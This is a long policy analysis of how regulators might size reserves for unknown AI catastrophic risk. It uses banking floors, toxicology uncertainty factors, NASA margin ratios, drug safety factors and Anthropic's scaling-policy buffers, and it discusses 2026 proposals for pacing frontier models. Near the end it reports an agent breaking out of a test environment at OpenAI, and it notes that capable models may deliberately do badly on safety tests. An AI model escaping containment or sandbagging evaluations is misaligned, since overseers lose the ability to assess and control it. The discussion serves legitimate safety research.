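As another safeguard, the European Union sets a floor on the total requirement a bank can calculate with its own models. The floor is 72.5% of what a standard method would give, so if the models give €50 million and the standard method €100 million, the bank must hold €72.5 million. According to a European Parliament text, the rule stems from an analysis after the 2008–2009 crisis, which found that banks' models tended to underestimate risk. Unlike the constant a, this floor depends on a second calculation whose settings the bank does not choose. An AI regulator could use such a floor only if it had a standard method for estimating catastrophic risk, and the frameworks published so far by AI developers and their critics don't provide one.

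Errors in a risk reserve are more serious than errors in bank capital. A bank that underestimates its risk still has capital to absorb some of the loss, but a risk reserve is only an entry in a calculation and absorbs nothing if the catastrophe happens.

### Multiplied factors in toxicology

Toxicologists often set a safe dose for people by taking the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and dividing it by several uncertainty factors. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *A Review of the Reference Dose and Reference Concentration Processes* (2002) describes five factors, which allow for differences in sensitivity among people, differences between animals and people, studies shorter than a lifetime, studies in which even the lowest dose did harm, and missing studies. Each factor is usually 10, so a dose of 100 milligrams becomes 1 milligram after two factors and 0.001 milligrams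 after all five.

The factor for missing studies works in the opposite direction from the ratio rule, because it makes the limit stricter when a chemical has been studied less. Assessors often use 3 if they lack either a study of harm before birth or a study of reproduction over two generations, and may use 10 if they lack both. An AI regulator might similarly multiply a developer's known risk by 3 for each listed hazard class it had skipped. B's 2 units would become 18, far over the target. But a developer that had examined nothing would report a known risk of zero, and multiplying would leave it at zero. Toxicologists avoid this problem by declining to set a limit when the most basic studies are missing, and an AI regulator could likewise refuse to consider a model until its developer had completed a minimum set of tests.

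EPA's reviewers also thought multiplication could go too far. They called a combined factor of 100,000 inappropriate because the five factors overlap, and recommended a maximum of 3,000. They advised against setting a limit when four or more areas needed the full factor of 10, and thought that if all five did, the data were probably too poor to support one. An AI regulator whose multiplied reserve exceeded the whole target would be in a similar position, and might do better to ask for more evidence than to calculate a larger reserve.

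The main criticism of multiplying factors is that it compounds caution. If each factor is large enough for a nearly worst case, their product is large enough for all the nearly worst cases to happen at once. *Percentiles of the Product of Uncertainty Factors for Establishing Probabilistic Reference Doses* (Gaylor and Kodell, 2000) estimates how large the combined factor must be to protect against about 95% of chemicals.

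| Number of factors | Multiplying tens | Gaylor and Kodell's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 33 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 900 |

By one estimate, the usual method is not cautious enough with one factor and is about eleven times too cautious with four. The estimate assumes that each factor varies from chemical to chemical, independently of the others. Given the spreads used, a factor of about 15 would be enough for 95% of chemicals to allow for differences between species, and another factor of about 15 would be enough for differences among people. Multiplying the two gives nearly 230, which would be enough for about 99% of chemicals. A combined factor of 46 would be enough for 95%, because few chemicals are extreme in both respects.

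The dispute continues over specific chemicals such as HFPO-DA, which manufacturers use to make fluoropolymers. EPA applied a combined factor of 3,000 to it in 2021. *Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data in the derivation of an oral reference dose for HFPO-DA* (2026) argues that this compounded the caution already in EPA's choice of which liver effects to count. It proposes a limit more than 300 times higher than EPA's, partly on the grounds that newer data make the factor of 10 for short studies unnecessary.

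Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, reject the idea that the usual uncertainty factors are worst cases. They found that toxicologists originally meant the factors to be adequate for ordinary purposes. They also compared several estimates of how often the standard combined factor of 100 is too small. The estimates ranged from under 5% of chemicals to nearly 40%, depending mostly on the distributions that researchers chose. For the analysis they considered best founded, they calculated 15 to 20% when the data came from rats. Since estimates vary this widely for chemicals after decades of animal testing, a regulator should not expect to calculate the right multiplier for AI.

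The objection that multiplying factors compounds caution also assumes that the factors are independent. If they were perfectly correlated, a chemical that was extreme in one respect would be extreme in the other, and the full factor of 230 would be needed to protect against 95% of chemicals. AI risk factors may be correlated too, because a developer working in haste may skip tests, underrate the hazards it does examine and install weak safeguards on the same model. Multiplying the factors would then be less excessive than Gaylor and Kodell's figures suggest.

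## Reserves weighted by novelty

A regulator could set the margin ratio m, the reserve divided by known risk, low for a familiar system and high for an unfamiliar one. NASA (2014) published a scale of this kind for spacecraft in the second volume of its *System Safety Handbook*. Benjamin and colleagues, who helped write the handbook, set out the evidence for the scale in their paper.

They report that NASA routinely required margins for a project's cost, schedule and mass, but not for the probability of losing a crew. The agency's outside safety panel objected in its 2014 report, warning that the actual risk of the new Space Launch System rocket and Orion capsule could be significantly higher than the calculated risk, especially on early flights. The panel asked for "a healthy margin" below the limit.

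### NASA's margin ratios

The scale applies before a system's first flight. In the table, a design is "new" if it uses new technology, combines existing technology in a new way, is scaled beyond what engineers understand, or is tightly coupled.

| Margin ratio m | Design | Time pressure | Priorities and management | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off | Not considered | Not considered | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Molniya/Soyuz after 125 flights |
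| About 1 | Not new | Mild at most | Safety ahead of cost and schedule, inclusive management | Delta, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | New | At least moderate | Cost and schedule at least equal to safety, management tending to be hierarchical | Atlas, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | New | Significant | Safety ahead of cost and schedule, inclusive management | Shuttle, first 75 flights, if it had already had the improvements made after the Columbia accident |
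| About 4 | New | Significant | Cost or schedule at least equal to safety, management tending to be hierarchical | Shuttle, first 75 flights |
| Up to 9 | New, with any scaling well beyond what engineers understand | Extreme | Cost or schedule well ahead of safety, highly hierarchical management | Molniya/Soyuz, first 75 flights |

Engineers scale a design beyond their knowledge when they keep enlarging or adjusting a successful design until it meets conditions they have never studied. Benjamin and colleagues cite an argument that 24 successful shuttle flights made NASA confident enough to keep fine-tuning the design until Challenger was lost on the 25th flight. Coupling is tight when parts share pipes, valves or automatic controls, so a failure in one can spread to others in ways the operators do not understand. Management matters because engineers who see a problem need a way to tell the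 people who can stop the launch.

Benjamin and colleagues consider a ratio of 4 typical for a complex system with little or no operating experience. They offer the scale as a guide to the usual margin and advise using other data where those fit better.

### Launch and reactor records

The launch data cover 19 systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of them had flown at least five times by 1999, and 21 of their 75 earliest launches (five each) failed, or 28%. The failure rate over all 3,665 launches by the 19 systems was about 7%, so early launches failed about four times as often as launches overall. These rates don't show how much of the early risk was unknown, because engineers may have expected new rockets to fail often. To find m, Benjamin and colleagues also needed an estimate of known risk.

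The paper's estimate for the space shuttle starts from a later reconstruction of the risk on every flight, which drew on the Challenger and Columbia accidents. One author then lowered the figures for the causes of those two accidents to approximate what a careful analyst would have calculated beforehand. Total risk was about 5 times this known risk just before the Challenger flight and about 3 times before the 87th flight.

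No one had made such risk assessments for the early rockets, so the paper uses their failure records instead. Atlas, an American rocket of the early Cold War, had its first ten failures within 19 flights, an initial failure rate of 53%. For Molniya and Soyuz, two closely related Soviet rockets, the fitted curves start at 72% for total risk and 7.3% for known risk, a ratio of about 10. The known-risk curve seems to come from the slow decline in the later record. If so, "known" means the risk left once the early faults were gone, which may differ from what Soviet engineers knew in 1957. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of estimating the initial failure rates have given significantly higher and lower results.

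| System | Total risk divided by known risk, early flights | Implied m | m on NASA's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molniya/Soyuz | 10 | 9 | Up to 9 |
| Space shuttle | 5 | 4 | About 4 |
| Atlas | 3 | 2 | About 2 |
| Delta | 1 | 0 | About 1 |

Delta is the best evidence that familiar parts reduce surprises. Its designers started from an earlier American rocket, Thor, which had failed in 5 of its 10 launches in its first year, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. By Delta's first flight, they had found most of Thor's hidden faults. The data imply a ratio of 0 for Delta, but the scale gives about 1. The difference may be deliberate caution, since few regulators would let a new rocket fly with no margin. If so, the lowest ratio for a new system comes from judgement and not from Delta's record.

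The reactor figures are similar in size. In 1975 the *Reactor Safety Study*, the first full modern risk assessment of nuclear power, put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is a rate of about 1 in 5,000, or 4 times the prediction. The first two happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of about 1 in 2,000, or 10 times the prediction.

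Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a hazard that the study had included. Three Mile Island became a meltdown mainly because of poor control-room instruments, which the study had left out, and no risk analysis at the time covered the kind of errors the operators made at Chernobyl. Counting Fukushima alone gives a rate of about 1 in 15,000, close to the prediction. On this reading, the analysts were roughly right about the hazards they examined, but most of the actual risk came from hazards they had not examined.

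But with only three accidents, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.8 to 12 times the prediction, so chance alone could explain the excess. Ending the count soon after the second accident also makes the early rate look higher. And the study's prediction was for American reactors, while two of the three accidents happened elsewhere.

Records of how equipment becomes more reliable point to lower ratios. In data on US Army helicopters, missiles and radar, initial risk was up to 6 times the risk of the mature system. Benjamin and colleagues assume, based on the shuttle, that better technology accounts for a factor of 2. That leaves total risk at about 3 times known risk, or m = 2.

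### Burn-down

The scale gives a ratio of 0 after 125 flights because of burn-down, the fall in unknown risk as operation reveals faults and engineers correct them. Early on, total risk fell by 1.8% per flight for all four launch systems. At that rate, it halves in about 40 flights and after 125 is about a tenth of its starting value (e^(−0.018 × 125) ≈ 0.105). On the fitted curves for Molniya and Soyuz, total risk falls from 72% to 7.6% over those 125 flights, while known risk falls only from 7.3% to 6.5%. The margin ratio therefore drops from about 9 to 0.2.

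Suppose a new system starts with 2 units of known risk and 8 of unknown risk, and known risk stays the same.

| Flights | Total risk | Known risk | Unknown risk | Ratio of unknown to known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 40 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 80 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The last row is an extrapolation, because Benjamin and colleagues fitted the curve only to flights where unknown risk was much larger than known risk.

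Once the reserve is no longer needed, someone has to decide who benefits. If the target stays at 10 units, the operator could drop safeguards and let known risk rise to about 8. If the regulator lowers the target to 2.5 units, the public benefits. NASA's approach is closer to lowering the target. It sets a threshold for total risk when a system enters service and a separate goal for after the system has operated long enough for engineers to find and fix its significant hidden faults.

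Risk can also rise again after a period of burn-down. The redesign after Challenger cut the shuttle's total risk by about 40%, and several later changes reduced it further. NASA then stopped using Freon to apply the insulating foam on the fuel tank, to comply with a directive from the workplace safety regulator. More debris began to hit the shuttle, which raised the total risk to the crew by about 80%, according to the later reconstruction. The change was small and had nothing to do with performance. A regulator that reduced the reserve based on the number of flights would have reduced it while the risk was rising.

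Burn-down also requires operators to suffer failures. Engineers could learn from ten lost Atlas rockets, but nobody can rely on catastrophes for lessons, so AI developers could copy the process only if hidden faults first appeared in much smaller incidents.

### Novelty mixed with haste

To scale the reserve with capability jumps, a regulator needs to know how much risk novelty alone adds. NASA's scale doesn't show this, because no two of its rows differ only in novelty. The row for Delta combines familiar technology with an unhurried schedule and a high priority for safety. Every row above it combines new technology with more time pressure, and most also have worse priorities and management.

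The closest comparison is between the rows for Delta and the improved shuttle, which both put safety first and have inclusive management. The ratio rises from about 1 for Delta to about 2 for the improved shuttle, but time pressure rises along with novelty, and the improved shuttle's figure is for flights that never took place. The other rows suggest that the organisation matters at least as much as novelty. Worse priorities and management raise the ratio from 2 to 4, with new technology and significant time pressure in both cases.

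The Atlas row is also hard to interpret. It lists moderate time pressure, a low priority for safety and hierarchical management, "but" a design that does involve new technology. The "but" suggests a "not" is missing. As printed, the row differs from the shuttle's mainly in time pressure, so moving from moderate to significant pressure doubles the ratio. With a "not" added, it would describe a familiar design built in a hurry. Atlas fits the printed version better, because its engineers designed it from scratch.

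Benjamin and colleagues describe each system by its novelty, time pressure, priorities and management, but four systems are too few to separate the effects of these causes, even with a perfectly worded scale. Many different weightings would fit the four ratios equally well. They also wrote the descriptions after they knew the ratios. No one has tested the scale by scoring new systems before their first flights and checking the scores against later failures.

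The shuttle is a poor example of the danger of novelty. Benjamin and colleagues call its technology fairly mature, because much of the launch vehicle came from the earlier Titan rocket and NASA had tested the new features extensively. Engineers knew before the accidents that rubber seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the shuttle. They underestimated both dangers, largely because earlier flights had gone well. The shuttle's ratio of 4 therefore reflects overconfidence about known hazards more than ignorance of new ones. Benjamin and colleagues also argue that thorough testing before the first flight can offset much of the advantage of familiar technology.

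NASA's later documents treat the ratios cautiously. In the *NASA Risk Management Handbook*, Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues (2024) kept the method as an example and listed seven warning signs, including new technology, time pressure and tight coupling. They warned that a total covering only identified hazards is "systematically non-conservative", meaning reliably too low. In their worked example, the known probability of losing a crew is 0.01 and total risk is 5 times as high, so the reserve is 0.04. But the example uses the category of the improved shuttle, for which the original scale gives a ratio of about 2 and a reserve of only 0.02. Dezfuli and colleagues present their figure as a supposition, so it may not be a revision, but the difference shows that the categories only loosely determine the numbers.

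The handbook also offers a method that doesn't use categories. Analysts take the outcomes of earlier projects with similar warning signs and subtract the outcome their own analysis predicts for the new one. If analysts estimate a cost of $2 billion from a project's identified problems, and comparable projects have cost $3 billion, the margin is $1 billion. There are no comparable outcomes to start from for AI catastrophes.

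NASA's more recent guidance focuses more on arguments than on ratios. In *Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework*, Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2025) ask each programme to state how much risk is acceptable and then to maintain an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that the mission stays within that limit. They note that demonstrating the level of risk directly would take a very large number of equivalent missions. The document has no section on margin ratios, so the ratios remain in NASA's guidance as an example of a method, with no sign that the agency requires them.

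### Novelty and surprises in process plants

Chemical and energy plants offer a larger test of whether novelty predicts surprises. *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979) covered energy plants, weapons and public works, and identified innovation as one of the main causes of error in cost estimates. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) then measured the effect for RAND, a research organisation. It used confidential data from 34 companies on 44 plants, most of them the first of their kind.

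They divided each cost estimate by the plant's actual cost, after removing the effects of inflation, strikes, bad weather and new regulations. The earliest estimates averaged 49% of the actual cost. Using 106 estimates for 40 plants, they found that each additional 10% of a plant's cost in commercially unproven technology lowered this ratio by about 3 percentage points, with other factors held constant. Suppose a conventional plant is estimated at $90 million and costs $100 million, a ratio of 90%. If half the plant's cost were in unproven technology, the same estimate would cover about 75% of the actual cost, which would be about $120 million.

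Novelty also predicted how well the plants worked. Merrow and colleagues measured each plant's output between 7 and 12 months after start-up as a percentage of its design capacity. The nine plants with no new process steps averaged 94%, and the others averaged 66%. Each new step lowered output by about 10 percentage points when other factors were equal.

This is better evidence than NASA's scale, because the sample is larger and the analysis separates novelty from several other causes. The measures of novelty were also available early in a project, when a planner could still act on them. But Merrow and colleagues tried many possible variables before settling on the two models, which explain 83% and 90% of the variation in the plants used to build them. The models would probably fit new plants less well. Neither model included time pressure, so haste may account for part of novelty's apparent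 effect. The outcomes were also higher costs and lower output, which can occur without endangering anyone.

The best measure of novelty depended on the outcome being predicted. The share of a plant's cost spent on new technology was the best predictor of cost growth, but the number of new steps was a much better predictor of output. Merrow and colleagues explain that one failed step can stop a whole plant, whether the step was cheap or expensive. An AI regulator would have the same choice between measures, but no record of catastrophes to test them against.

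New combinations of proven steps had almost no correlation with cost growth and only a weak one with output, and they added nothing to the model of output once it included the other factors. This finding conflicts with NASA's scale, which counts a new combination of existing technology as a form of novelty. The disagreement matters for AI because a developer may connect an existing model to new tools without changing the model. But a sample of 43 plants could easily miss a modest effect, and chemical engineers may predict how proven steps will interact more reliably than AI developers can predict how a model will use a new tool.

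Engineers' knowledge from earlier plants mattered at least as much as the number of new steps. Engineers size equipment by calculating how much heat and material will flow through each step. For some plants they could take these figures from earlier plants, and for others they had to work them out from theory. The number of new steps explained about 45% of the variation in output, and adding the share of figures that came from real plants raised this to 80%. The two measures were not significantly correlated, so a plant with few new steps could still be poorly understood. This suggests that a regulator should ask how much of a model's behaviour its developer can predict from earlier models, as well as how new the model is.

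### Safety factors for new drugs

Drug regulators already ask for larger margins when a product is novel. In the first human trial of a drug, researchers have only laboratory and animal data to judge what dose is safe. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials for Therapeutics* (2005) recommends taking the highest dose that does no significant harm in animals, converting it to an equivalent human dose, and dividing by a safety factor, usually 10. If that dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram in rats, the equivalent human dose is about 8 milligrams per kilogram (50/6.2), and the first volunteers receive at most 0.8.

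The factor covers people's greater sensitivity to a drug and "unexpected toxicities", so it is partly a reserve for unidentified hazards. The FDA suggests a larger factor when a drug acts on a target in the body that no one has tested in people, because animal data are a less certain guide in that case. A smaller factor may be suitable for a drug from a well-understood class, if it behaves like the others and its harmful effects are predictable, reversible and easy to monitor.

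The FDA guidance does not specify how much to add for novelty. Under it, the size of any change to the safety factor is "largely a matter of judgment", and researchers should explain their reasoning, particularly for factors below 10. Novelty is one of twelve reasons for a larger factor. Several of the others concern how bad a surprise would be, such as harm that is irreversible or comes without warning signs. NASA's ratios do not account for severity because they cover only the probability of a loss. An AI regulator that copied the FDA could require a larger reserve when an ability would leave little time to respond to misuse, even if the ability was familiar.

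The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) also tells researchers to consider a drug's novelty when they choose a safety factor, but gives no number. Under the guideline, researchers who doubt that animal results apply to people can start from the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect, instead of the highest dose that did no harm in animals. They then rely less on the doubtful evidence, whereas a larger safety factor would only divide the same doubtful figure by a larger number. The AI equivalent would be to begin with very limited access to a model instead of enlarging the margin on an estimate of known risk that nobody trusts.

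The agency also says that drugs whose effects are highly specific to humans are harder to assess from animal data, but not always riskier. Neither regulator offers evidence that novel drugs harm more volunteers or that larger safety factors have prevented harm. Their guidance shows that regulators can base margins on novelty in practice, but not that novelty predicts surprises.

### Scoring a frontier model and a minor update

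NASA designed its scale for spacecraft, so almost every term has to be interpreted loosely to apply to AI. The two releases in the earlier example have a target of 10 units and 8 units of known risk. The frontier model, with its ninefold jump in effective compute, is scaled beyond what its engineers understand, so its design counts as new. The minor update uses no new methods.

| Release | How the scorer sees the developer or its record | m | Reserve fraction f | Room for known risk |
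|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Significant time pressure, safety comes first | 2 | 67% | 3.3 units |
| Frontier model | Significant time pressure, launch date matters at least as much as safety | 4 | 80% | 2 units |
| Frontier model | Extreme time pressure, launch date matters far more than safety | 9 | 90% | 1 unit |
| Minor update | Mild time pressure, safety comes first | 1 | 50% | 5 units |
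| Minor update | Equivalent to a model with a long record and stable risk | 0 | 0% | 10 units |

If the frontier model scores 4 and the update scores 1, the reserve fractions are 80% and 50%. Even the update would need a reserve of 5 units, far more than the 10% customary in water regulation. At the top of the scale, a small increase in f makes the rule much stricter. Going from a ratio of 4 to 9 raises f only from 80% to 90%, but it halves the room for known risk from 20% to 10%.

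The update would need no reserve if it qualified for a ratio of 0, which depends on what counts as a flight. A popular model would pass 125 flights almost immediately if each conversation counted as one, but no model would ever reach 125 if each release did. The scale also requires evidence that the risk has levelled off, and a few years without a catastrophe provide very little. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 per year, a developer would need about 30,000 years of operation without one.

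A more awkward problem is that the same company makes both releases. If it is rushing the frontier model, it is probably rushing the update too, so the update doesn't meet the conditions for a ratio of 1. The printed scale has no row for a familiar design built in a hurry. A regulator might choose 2, which would leave 3.3 units for known risk, the same as for a frontier model from a company that puts safety first.

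The scale also takes little account of the size of the jump. A model with nine times the effective compute of its predecessor and one with thirty times would both count as scaled beyond what engineers understand, and would get the same ratio unless the scorer thought one of them went "well beyond" it. Most of the difference between a ratio of 2 and one of 9 comes from judgements about the company. An outside body would have to make those judgements, because the developer has an interest in them, as Boeing had in calling its software an addition to an existing system. Any ratio would also apply to a figure for known risk that could be far too low without the full assessment NASA requires.

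These objections weaken the case for the specific numbers more than the case for the ordering. Delta and the process plants both support a larger reserve for the frontier model than for the update, but not 80% over 60% or 90%. A regulator could also score the model and the company separately, adding one amount for unfamiliar technology and another for haste and poor priorities. The developer could reduce the second amount by slowing down and putting safety first, but it couldn't reduce the first without giving up what is new about the model. On NASA's scale, better priorities and management would lower the ratio from 4 to 2 and raise the room for known risk from 2 units to 3.3.

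## Limiting the jump instead of enlarging the reserve

A developer can limit how much is new in a model by taking a smaller step. If it plans a model with nine times the effective compute of its last fully assessed one, it could first build and assess a model with three times the compute. People who favour this approach think a reserve is the wrong tool for a large leap, because nobody knows how big the reserve should be. They would keep each step small enough for the last assessment to remain a useful guide to the next model.

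Smaller steps reduce risk only if the developer learns something between them. Suppose a ninefold jump adds 8 units of unknown risk and each threefold jump adds 4. If the developer finds and fixes half of the unknown risk after the first threefold jump, 2 units remain, and the second jump raises the total to a peak of 6 instead of 8. If the developer finds nothing, unknown risk still reaches 8 units, but later.

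A limit on the step also depends on a guess about unknown risk. Suppose unknown risk rises by 1 unit with each doubling of effective compute since the last full assessment. With a 10-unit target and 8 units of known risk, a developer has room for two doublings, or a fourfold step. A ninefold step is about 3.2 doublings, so the developer would have to cut known risk to 6.8 units. For this developer, "no step above fourfold" and "1 unit of reserve per doubling" have the same effect. But the reserve rule would let a developer with only 2 units of known risk take eight doublings, a 256-fold step, and nobody should trust a guess about unknown risk over a step that large. A fixed limit would prevent it, and a regulator could enforce that limit without relying on the developer's own estimate of known risk.

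### Anthropic's interval and buffer

The best-documented rule of this kind comes from the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) published that September. The policy sorted models into AI safety levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. The company promised to pause training before a model outgrew the security measures already in place.

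Developers train models in large increments, and serious tests take time, so a company can train a model past a capability threshold before it notices. To prevent this, Anthropic planned to test for level 3 abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. The tests would include a safety buffer, so that a model that only just triggered a warning should still need roughly six times as much effective compute to reach the level of concern.

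The buffer has to be larger than the interval between tests. If the level of concern is 600 on some scale of effective compute, a sixfold buffer means that the tests trigger at 100. In the worst case, a model passes a test just below 100, and with a fourfold interval the next test is due just below 400. The model sets off the warning at that test and can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before it reaches 600, which gives the testers time to finish while training continues. In general, a buffer of b and an interval of k leave room for growth by a factor of b/k. If b is smaller than k, the model can cross the level of concern before anyone tests it again.

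| Interval | Buffer | Tests trigger at | Latest first warning | Room left before 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3x | 200 | 800 | None, already a third over |
| 4x | 4x | 150 | 600 | None |
| 4x | 6x | 100 | 400 | 1.5x |
| 2x | 6x | 100 | 200 | 3x |

Anthropic thought that higher safety levels might need the shorter interval in the last row. Even with a sixfold buffer, a factor of 1.5 is not much room. The company acknowledged that nobody could put a true upper limit on what a model can do, so testers may underestimate it. If they miss a technique worth a doubling of effective compute, a model at 200 looks like a model at 100, and the first warning can come as late as 800.

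Under the policy, if a test gave a warning and the security measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they weren't ready, it would pause and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

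All of this guards against overshooting a named threshold. Suppose a hazard that no test covers appears at 250. The model passes its tests just below 100 and sets off the level 3 warning just below 400, so the hazard appears between them undetected. A tenfold buffer would make the same tests trigger sooner. This could help by accident, because a pause over biological weapons also stops the unnamed hazard from growing, but the developer would resume training without knowing about it.

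Anthropic said it did not expect its tests to be comprehensive and had concentrated on the catastrophes it thought most likely to arise first. For later hazards, it mainly promised to define the tests for level 4 before it trained any level 3 model, which it compared with "building the airplane while flying it". The promise gave researchers a deadline for naming new hazards, but it could not cover hazards they failed to anticipate.

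Anthropic revised the policy several times and rewrote it in February 2026 around risk reports, a roadmap for its safety work and recommendations for the industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the reports give the company's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. Anthropic can use them to say that it considers the industry's risk unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. If that decision rests partly on marginal risk, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Under the 2023 policy, a confirmed warning without the matching security measures led to a pause, whereas the new policy lets the company publish its reasoning and continue. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the change by arguing that the old policy had perverse effects that could have grown as models became more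 capable. Its author doubts that either version could keep the risk low.

### Proposals for shared limits

Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI returned to the idea of limits in the autumn of 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that developers should slow capability growth so that prevention could keep up.

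On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should mark out the steps by comparing their models' perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. (Pretraining loss is an equivalent measure.) Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that, under the proposal, developers would promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they understood what their models were doing and had better tools for monitoring them. They would also agree on ways to test models and to check each other's safety claims. On OpenAI's published scale, GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99 and the company's latest models score below 0.8. Pachocki did not say where on this scale the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

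Eight days later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where that threshold should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to developers that didn't.

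Altman added that the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases", as quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). How strict such limits are would depend on who judges that confidence. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on technology and learning, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is too harsh, because OpenAI says it halted work on its strongest models in September after an agent broke out of a test environment. But the company decided on that pause itself, and it wants shared rules partly because the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

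Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. As he described Pachocki's idea, each developer could independently promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. He listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss, and noted that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the trend among openly available models holds for other models.

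These proposals would limit a model's level of capability, which restricts the size of a jump only if the limits are close together. If OpenAI's next two limits were at 0.75 and 0.65, a developer that met the conditions for passing the first could go straight to the second, and a single assessment would cover the whole distance. Anthropic's fourfold interval applied wherever a model was on the scale.

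Closely spaced limits would not show which hazards lie between them either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Even so, the 2026 proposals are more useful against unnamed hazards than the 2023 buffer was, because of the condition they attach. A test for biological weapons can only detect whether a model can help with biological weapons, but a tool that shows what a model is doing might reveal a hazard nobody had listed.

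Anthropic has also limited the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that this delay could grow over time. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Amodei's proposed law would require a delay of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment.

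A waiting period gives testers time but doesn't limit how large a jump the next model can be. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposed that once self-improvement took off, AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits would add 84 days, or 360 to 540 days at the length Amodei proposes for the law.

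### Whether to take the step at all

Häggström also argues that slowing AI development isn't enough. He compares it to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where a driver who can't see the edge has to stop, not slow to 50. Westover (2026) adds in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake early, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. Lifland (2026), who works with Westover at the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely.

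The disagreement depends partly on whether a new hazard will first appear in a mild form, which would give developers taking small steps a chance to notice it and stop. Otherwise, any step could be the fatal one, and smaller steps would only delay the disaster. The escape at OpenAI is some evidence that hazards appear in a mild form first, since the company noticed it and paused. But Anthropic's 2023 policy had already listed a model escaping during internal use as a danger, so the incident is weak evidence about hazards that nobody has listed.

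The most detailed argument against relying on small steps comes from Collman, Rogero and Brewer in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They examined five developers' safety frameworks from 2023 to 2025. They compared managing AI risk to crossing a minefield, where a person should avoid the mines a detector can find, improve the detector, and also avoid the mines it can't find. They found that the frameworks made some attempt to address detectable hazards but almost none to address undetectable ones.

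OpenAI's framework promised new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, half the interval in Anthropic's policy. Collman and colleagues replied that nobody knows how often is often enough, and that OpenAI was in effect hoping a 1.5-fold increase could never produce something dangerous. A large jump also makes the tests less trustworthy, because a highly capable model may deliberately do badly on them. Since abilities tend to improve together, a model that crosses a listed threshold may also have crossed an unlisted one, which the safeguards for the listed hazard might not cover.

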